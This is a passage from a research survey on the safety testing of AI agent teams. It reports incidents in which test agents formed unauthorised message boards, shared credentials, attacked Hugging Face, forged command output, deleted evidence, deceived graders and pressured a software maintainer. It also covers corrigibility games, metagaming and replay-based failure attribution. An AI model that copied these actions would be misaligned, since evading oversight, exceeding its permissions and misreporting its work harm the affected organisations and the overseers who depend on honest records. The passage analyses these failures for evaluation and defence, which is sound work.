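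According to Swarm traces, the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive, searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test, and tried to delete evidence of their work. In the transcripts, agents often planned to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely seemed concerned about people. Deleting files, however, would hide an attack from people too, whatever the agents intended.

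The traces also went back to June. The analysis began when a start-up's founders learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product that month. Another report had already found agents using outside websites to share answers to test questions. So the agents had been cooperating without authorisation outside OpenAI's network before the July attack.

### A smaller case in Britain

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another case of agents cooperating across tests that should have been separate. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

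In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Anderson identifies these agents as instances of Mythos 5.

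This incident was far smaller than the OpenAI one, and most of the unauthorised actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI has not established how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But as in the OpenAI incident, a model used a public record to pass help to agents it had never interacted with, and this model came from a different company and was being tested by a different organisation.

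### What caused the incident

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. Its report and the other accounts also discuss reduced safeguards and the main model's training.

The evidence is strongest for impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some difference is expected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to look for help. But agents also explained in the transcripts that they were looking for another way because the intended one could not work.

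However, an impossible task was not enough by itself to lead an agent to join the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total joined the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join when they had more room to reason, which supports its view that persistence also mattered. In the British tests, faulty instructions sometimes made the challenge seem impossible, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

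Reduced safeguards made the attack easier. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Wijk and colleagues did not assess those filters but think they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and harness of an ordinary OpenAI product. If that preliminary result holds up, the missing instructions made the agents more likely to attempt an attack, which the missing filters would not have done.

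The effect of training agents to work as helpers is harder to judge. OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes agents carried this habit over to unofficial channels. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication changed little, but serious cases, such as sharing data that should have stayed private, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the same run could also have taught agents other bad habits. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train a second version of the model without the collaboration tool and give both versions the same chance to communicate.

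Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models in a similar way, which would help explain the British case. Anderson would find this explanation somewhat reassuring. It would be more worrying if agents had learned to band together as a general strategy because doing so earns rewards.

Finally, the main model had trained while the first message board existed. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one training run. OpenAI thinks this history made a message board a more obvious idea.

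The way the July board began neither confirms nor refutes this. PHASEONE10841 was searching the package service for code and only later realised that it could leave messages there. It seems to have worked out the idea itself, but a habit learned in training could look the same. The British case shows at least that agents can start cooperating in this way without having trained on OpenAI's board.

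Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the incident had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Improvised cooperation evidently did not need a rare combination of circumstances, although an attack on this scale may have. Cotra says the incident may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" in an interview about the investigation, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*.

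### Do such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows one by Hu and Mallen about how such groups could indirectly lead to AI systems taking power. It has three parts:

- An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- If agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals give them more reason to seek influence, so those goals spread further.
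- When people or accidents break up groups, the more persistent and secretive ones survive.

Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed, and the transcripts give only limited support for the first part. Agents did look for help when they could not succeed alone, but they were stuck because their tasks were faulty, and they were only trying to pass a test.

There is little sign that this goal grew. The agents' methods became far more ambitious, moving from a request for advice to a general cheat and then to an attack on another company. Some also wanted broader capabilities that might be useful to their peers, but they still judged the results by whether they would help with the test. The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's network might connect to the programs it had to attack, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

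Some agents put the group's success ahead of their own, a real change in what they were working for. This could make a group more dangerous even if its goal stays modest, because agents willing to fail individually can run experiments that others would avoid.

As an example of persistence, Anderson cites the new board that agents built after OpenAI wiped the old one. OpenAI's report shows that on-call staff had detected the first board, contrary to what Anderson believes. The new board's founder had apparently never seen the old one, so the new board looks more like the same model responding to the same conditions than the survival of a particularly persistent group. The agents of July 19, which reused their predecessors' keys and code, are a better example of persistence, but they inherited a set of tools, and there is no sign that they inherited a larger goal.

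The incident is also a poor test of whether goals become more ambitious over time. The agents had nearly identical aims from the start, so there were few competing goals to spread, and most of the important agents had stopped within four days of the board's first message.

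## How to test whether a team is safe

Testing each agent separately is not enough, because a team of safe agents can still be unsafe. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers got past the safeguards by having Claude divide the attack into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other Claude agents.

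That failure needed an attacker. Two studies suggest that a group can also be less safe than its members when nobody is attacking it.

### When agents accept correction only on their own

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game to show why an agent might prefer to be corrigible. The agent does not know whether an action would do good or harm. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who does know. Waiting is attractive because the person will usually stop a harmful action. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies the case of two agents.

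Waiting also has a cost, because the person sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose that the agent's beliefs about the value of acting follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An uncertain agent gains more from waiting, and an agent with an error-prone overseer gains less.

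In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other is worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each cell shows the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

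| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because launching prevents the manager from running only campaign 2. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). The only stable outcome, in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone, is that both launch without asking. Both then expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

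The formula shows why. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's decision depends on the difference its own campaign would make, which is 0.4 times the gap between the two campaigns' values. That difference has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. The limit therefore falls to 0.16, and because the mean is above it, agent 1 is too confident to wait. With milder beliefs of 0.1 and −0.1, either agent would wait even if the other launched.

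Corrigibility carries over to any number of agents when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because small departures from that sum can break corrigibility. For example, if running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 stops waiting, while one with a mean of 0.2 keeps waiting. Whether a departure breaks corrigibility therefore depends on how close the agents already are to the limit.

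In the model, the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and calculate expected values exactly. The result also depends on the manager making mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than launching if the manager always chose correctly. The proof therefore shows that testing agents separately cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but not how often real teams would fail.

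In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler example with two nations' cyber-defence agents. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. A test in which the agents happened to expect each other to wait would miss the worse outcome, where both act.

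### The same model, alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a group of agents in different roles, using the same model for the same 12 jobs. The researchers based ten of the jobs on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In these, the model acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal for a client. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow its profits. They based that job on Countrywide Financial, which grew its profits through discriminatory lending and later paid a $335 million settlement.

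In the other two jobs, a software team built a news recommendation system and a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team could get more views in the news job by recommending false stories, and cut costs in the sepsis job by leaving patients untreated. The researchers ran each consultancy job 15 times and each software job 50 times.

Business results and ethics each received a score from 0 to 1. An AI grader scored the proposals' ethics by how well they followed principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The software scored higher on ethics if it recommended fewer false stories or missed fewer cases of sepsis. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's.

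| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations served the client better than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. In the consultancy setting, part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals still left 78% of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the AI grader did. They gave organisations 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the AI grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85.

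The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, when an agent did raise a concern, the others often ignored the concern and stopped emailing that agent. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

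The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings. In the third, the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in an organisation, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

The study shows that how a model behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team, and that a newer model may fix this for one job but not another. It doesn't show that teams usually behave worse than single agents, because the researchers chose jobs that set profit against ethics and all of these models are now old.

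### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an evaluator runs a team of 1,000 agents 20 times and nothing goes wrong. If the question is whether the team as a whole fails, the evaluator has 20 observations, not 20,000. The agents in a run read the same shared record and react to one another, so one message can change how the whole team behaves.

If a team fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

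p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, p is about 14%. Treating the 20,000 agents as independent would give 0.015%, which is more than 900 times too low.

Testing large teams is expensive. The second Fermat team used about 2 billion output tokens. A run of that size would cost about $80,000 at $40 per million output tokens, the list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The text that the agents read would cost extra. A developer testing its own model would pay less than the list price.

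| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Output tokens at list price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $80,000 |
| 5 | 45% | $400,000 |
| 20 | 14% | $1.6 million |
| 59 | 5% | $4.7 million |
| 299 | 1% | $24 million |

Comparing two versions of a team also takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard cuts failures from 30% of runs to 10%, an evaluator needs about 60 runs with the safeguard and 60 without it.

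Questions about individual agents, such as what share of them cheat, need fewer runs because each run provides more than one independent observation. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.05 count as about 20 independent ones, so 20 runs would count as about 400.

Evaluators can also learn more from each run by saving the state of a team at a risky moment, such as when an agent finds a leaked password, and restarting many copies from there. This lets them estimate how often teams go wrong after that moment, but not how often teams reach it. Another option is to count early signs of trouble, which are more common than disasters. For example, agents at OpenAI were leaving one another notes on the package service two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

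### What can make a team look safer than it is

Some failures are likely only in large teams. If each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board, a board will appear in 1% of runs with ten agents and in 63% of runs with 1,000. Other failures take time to develop. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days after agents set up the July message board, so a test lasting one afternoon would have missed it.

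A team can also seem safe because it fails at its task. For example, agents that cannot send emails will not send harmful ones. Evaluators should therefore report how much of its task a team completed alongside how often it misbehaved. They should also test the team with the prompts and harness it will have in practice, since OpenAI's preliminary results after the Hugging Face incident suggest that these can matter a great deal.

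Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model's work. OpenAI measures metagaming by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. This could miss some cases, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes there better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information.

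One agent in a team can pass its guess about the test to all the others. The guess can change behaviour even when it is wrong. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to get past a transcript check that did not exist.

Finally, information can leak from one run to another. In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, agents found messages or tools that agents in other runs had left behind. This can cause misbehaviour. It also undermines the statistics, because 20 runs that share a package service or leave files on the same public website are not 20 independent observations.

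Each run needs a fresh copy of every service that agents can write to. If the agents have internet access, evaluators also need to remove any accounts and files the agents leave on outside websites. A program can search each transcript for text or credentials from earlier runs. If failures become more common in later runs of the same test, something may be carrying over between runs.

### Controlled experiments and open-ended trials

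In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature and keep the rest the same so they can tell what caused any difference. Vaid made a small change, giving the same cheat different labels. Shen and colleagues made a larger one. They kept the model the same but changed the number of agents, their roles and how they communicated, so their main comparison can't show which of these mattered. A controlled experiment also covers only the failures that researchers thought to look for.

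Open-ended trials can find failures that nobody expected. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a February 2026 trial in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran day and night on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

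In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash later revealed that it was keeping a secret, though not what the secret was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed. Ash reset the account, lost access to its owner's mail setup, and didn't properly check that the password was gone.

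The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents disclosed sensitive information, took instructions from strangers and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one good example. They did not try to measure how often they happen, which would be difficult with twenty people each looking for weaknesses in different ways. They also let untrusted people message the agents, ignoring the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

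The trial is weaker evidence about teams that work on their own. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Many of the failures therefore involved an agent and a person and might not appear in a team that has no contact with outsiders.

### Simulated worlds

A simulated world lets researchers watch agents for weeks without putting real people at risk. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. Agents could use more than 120 tools, including tools for stealing, punching and arson, although the rules prohibited all three. They earned and traded credits, lost energy over time, and could change the rules by a 70% vote. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

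In four of the towns, all the agents ran on the same model. The fifth had a mixture of the four models.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many, until all had died within four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, mostly early on | 12 |

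The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deception. In a typical case, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, although the records showed it still had some. The GPT-5-mini town had little crime and no confirmed deception, but its agents failed to work together and all died. A safety test that counted only crimes would have rated these two towns the best despite the deception and deaths.

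The deception figures also show why evaluators should check an AI grader's work. An AI model flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12 against the town's records. Seven were not deceptive, and nobody could check the other nine. In some of the false alarms, the agent had truthfully reported a theft or fire. The counts may also be too low, because the grader could have missed some lies.

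Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents broke no rules in their own town but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed town, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that bad influence can spread too.

The evidence for this is thin. The Claude figure comes from three actions out of 8,168, all by the same agent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so even agents with the same model and neighbours can differ more than tenfold. Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each, which gives a comparison of whole towns just one observation per condition.

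The researchers also suggest that early behaviour could predict how a town will turn out, since the towns had clearly diverged within a week. To test this, they would have to predict the outcomes of new runs from the first few days and then check whether the predictions were right.

Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models, so the results may not apply to each company's best models. They work for Emergence, which sells businesses agents and software for managing them, according to Tech Monitor. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, although it has released its prompts and logs so that others can check the study.

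These kinds of test can support one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, with the possible harm increasing gradually. An organisation might start with a simulation, then have people try to break the system, and then watch it closely in limited use. If an open-ended trial uncovers a new failure, a controlled experiment can help find its cause.

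### What developers test before release

In August 2026, Anderson found only a few team-level tests in system cards, and none were by Google DeepMind. Anthropic includes its basic tests of Claude Opus 5 teams in its capabilities assessment, under "multi-agent orchestration". Anthropic's experiments on conflict, collusion and group decisions appeared in a separate research report.

The main tests added since then are for individual agents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI now requires models of this kind to pass alignment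 tests before its staff can use them widely.

These tests measure how an agent reacts to a task it can't complete, which was one cause of the incident. But a low failure rate for single agents may not be low enough for a large team. If 1% of agents would overstep their limits, a team of 1,000 would have about ten such agents, and any of them could recruit others. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

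Anthropic's newer cards also include tests of agents. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic tested whether agents would help with malicious coding or run influence campaigns, and whether hidden instructions in the material they read could hijack them. Influence campaigns and hidden instructions appear again in November, in the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These tests measure how an agent responds to an attacker, but not how agents influence one another.

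OpenAI's new test could be extended to teams. An evaluator could give impossible tasks to some agents in a large group and let every agent in the group write to a shared service. The evaluator would record whether any agent started an unauthorised message board, how many joined it, the worst thing they did, and whether any agent told a person about it. Repeating the test with agents that could not contact one another would show how much of the misbehaviour came from working as a group.

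## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A test can show that a team fails without showing what to fix. Suppose a team is building a payment service. On Monday, agent A measures how many payments per second the database can handle. It uses an outdated version of the database, which happens to be just as fast as the current one. The result is 500, but agent A writes 5,000 in the shared record as the limit. Agent B copies the figure into a summary, and agent C designs the service around it. On Wednesday, agent D tests the finished service, which crashes at 2,000 payments per second.

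The failure appeared in D's test, but D did nothing wrong. The first wrong step was A's use of the outdated version, which did no harm. The step to correct was A's note. *ReCast* (2026) gives a common definition of such a step, called a decisive error. A step is a decisive error if the run succeeds when everything before the step is kept the same, the step is replaced with a correct one, and the run continues from there. The earliest decisive error is the root cause. Choosing the earliest is a convention, since B or C could also have prevented the crash by checking A's result.

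*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found mistakes in 36.9% of successful runs, so a mistake in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure.

### Two studies from 2025

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of team failures developed from 150 transcripts and applied to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven popular frameworks for building teams. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, failures between agents (such as ignoring what another agent said) and poor checking of results. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

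MAST shows which failures are common, but not which ones cause a run to fail. Checking failures, for instance, were also common in successful runs. The teams it covered shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that each keep a private context, which fail in new ways, such as never discovering what a teammate can do.

The other study introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step the decisive error occurred. It has 184 failed runs, averaging 22 steps. A language model read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best accuracy was about 54% for the agent but only 14% for the step.

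### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Accuracy on short logs has improved. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five published methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs when using the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that filters out irrelevant steps before a model reads the log. In its own tests, it reports accuracy of 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step.

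Failures are much harder to trace in long logs. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and the root cause typically comes 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but left the hotel total wrong. The table shows how well six methods did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

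| Method | Right role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Read one step at a time | 22.2% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 23.0% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| ECHO: several analyses and a vote | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| FALAT: trace dependencies between steps | 19.0% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA: find suspect steps, then check earlier instructions | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |

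RCTA, which Zhang and colleagues designed, did best. It scored 51.1% for identifying the role at fault, only 10.8 points more than the 40.3% a method would score by always naming the role most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources.

People find the task hard too. When two annotators independently read the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a method that picks a different step from the official answer may still have found a reasonable one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes asking for a set of plausible causes, each with a reason.

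*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by creating the errors. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But these runs average only 7.5 steps, and inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

Early errors may also be the hardest for models to locate, and other agents have the most time to build on them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that in runs of one system, Magentic-One, models located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last.

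### Reading a log and replaying a run

The cheapest way to trace a failure is to have a model read the log, but a log cannot show what would have happened if one step had been different.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a failed run many times from different points and counted how often it succeeded from each. A step that causes the failure should lower the chance of success.

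In the payment example, suppose the team starts with an 80% chance of success. The outdated database doesn't change this. A's note lowers the chance to 30% rather than zero, because B or C might still check the figure. B's summary lowers it to 20%, and C's design lowers it to zero. A's note therefore accounts for five-eighths of the loss, B's summary for one-eighth, C's design for a quarter and D's test for none.

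The researchers applied the method to coding agents working alone. For 47 failed runs by one agent, they compared the measurements with the first mistakes that four OpenAI models marked after reading the transcripts. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers matched the step where the measured chance of success fell most, and at 66% of the marked steps it did not fall at all. Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a model had marked a mistake did not help.

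This is strong evidence against using such labels to decide where to restart, but 7 in 188 probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers asked for the first mistake, not the most damaging one. They also fully confirmed the location of the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. A small drop is easy to miss with as few as 16 continuations on each side of a marked step.

Replaying is expensive. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average. For a team like the second Fermat team, that many continuations, each covering half the run, would cost about $13 million at the list price used earlier.

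Some runs cannot be replayed. Shen, Tang and colleagues could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because the programs in the others printed values that changed each time. Runs by a team with internet access would be even harder to replay, since nobody can restore other people's websites to an earlier state or unsend an email.

Even a run that seems to restart correctly may differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

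The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing copies with one another would have missed the fault, so a replay needs to be checked against the original run. The differences did not change the final result in this experiment, but the researchers did not test whether they would matter with a model making the decisions.

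A model's choices vary between runs, so a run that failed by chance may succeed when replayed with nothing changed. One successful replay therefore proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead runs many continuations and compares how often each outcome occurs.

An investigator also has to decide what to change in a replay. Correcting A's figure in D's context on Wednesday tests whether D would have acted differently with better information, but it leaves C's faulty design in place, so the service would still crash. To learn whether A's note caused the crash, the investigator has to correct the note on Monday and rerun everything from there.

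### Following the links between steps

If the team recorded its sources, an investigator can trace the crash back through C's design, B's summary and A's note without reading everything else. This takes little work, but the investigator can't go further back if an agent failed to name its source. A recorded source also shows only that the information was available to an agent, not that it affected what the agent did.

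Instructions passed between agents are especially useful for tracing a failure. LongRCA Bench counts an instruction as the root cause if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out, but counts the recipient's step if the recipient departs from a sound instruction. RCTA looks up the recorded instruction to tell these cases apart. FALAT also traces dependencies but had the lowest score, so tracing dependencies is not enough by itself. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the recorded instructions helped.

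The methods work best together because links can narrow thousands of steps to a few possible causes, and the investigator can then replay only those.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult it is to trace a failure in a large team. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript that mentioned the message board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300.

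To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases, the likely author but not the action in six, and neither in one.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as trying to alert a human, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random sample, and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

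A search like this can miss behaviour that nobody thought to describe. An early search for deception overlooked agents that had forged the output of their own commands. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". After the investigators added a search for tampering, they found forged output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That search still missed some known cases. All the forgeries they found were small tests, but a more thorough forgery would be harder to detect.

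The AI agents doing the analysis also made mistakes. One invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another reported a malicious code submission without making clear that the submission's harmless-looking description was deceptive. The investigators also misread some of the evidence. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

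The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the time. When they tested these estimates against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such errors can obscure who influenced whom. Three agents seem to have forged output before the agent whose method spread on the board, but the investigators cannot rule out that the estimated times are wrong.

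The investigators' evidence was incomplete. Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, some transcripts ended early, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first board. They also could not run the main model to replay its decisions. Their account of why agents joined the attack therefore depends heavily on what the agents wrote at the time.

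### What a log must hold

These problems suggest what a team should record before anything goes wrong:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full text in each agent's context at each step | Seeing what the agent knew when it acted |
| The time of every action, from one clock | Putting different agents' actions in order |
| Every item an agent reads or writes, with its version and sources | Following an error from one agent to the next |
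| Instructions passed between agents | Separating inherited errors from new ones |
| The model, its settings and regular saved states, including random number generators | Replaying the run |
| Commands and their results, recorded where agents cannot change them | Detecting forged output |

Records of what agents read are easy to neglect. The message board preserved what agents posted, but to find out who had acted on a message, the investigators had a model pick out the most important messages each agent had read.

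### Failures with no single author

A failure cannot always be traced to one step, even with a perfect log. Suppose C's code also has a bug that crashes the service at 1,000 payments per second. Correcting only A's figure would no longer prevent the crash, and neither would fixing only the bug. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) blames the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but here neither correction reduces it on its own. *Causal Agent Replay* can divide the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each correction's effect over every order in which the corrections could be made. Here, each error gets half the blame.

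A run can also decline gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues call a failure "erosion" when no single step accounts for at least half of the loss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) excludes runs with no single decisive mistake from its analysis of first mistakes. Accuracy figures based on such a selection don't cover the failures that are hardest to attribute.

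In the Hugging Face attack, PHASEONE10841 seems to have started the search for credentials by asking for them on the board. Another agent found some, and yet another was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers. Stopping any one of them might not have prevented the attack, since hundreds of other agents had similar goals and could read the same messages.

In such cases, the most useful cause to find may be something all the agents had in common, such as impossible tasks or a shared package service. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that separates agents' errors from faults in the task by running code and tests as well as reading the log. To test a cause that affects the whole team, an investigator would have to change it for every agent, for example by replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones. They would then need to compare many runs with and without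 the change.

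## Safeguards for agent teams and the evidence for them

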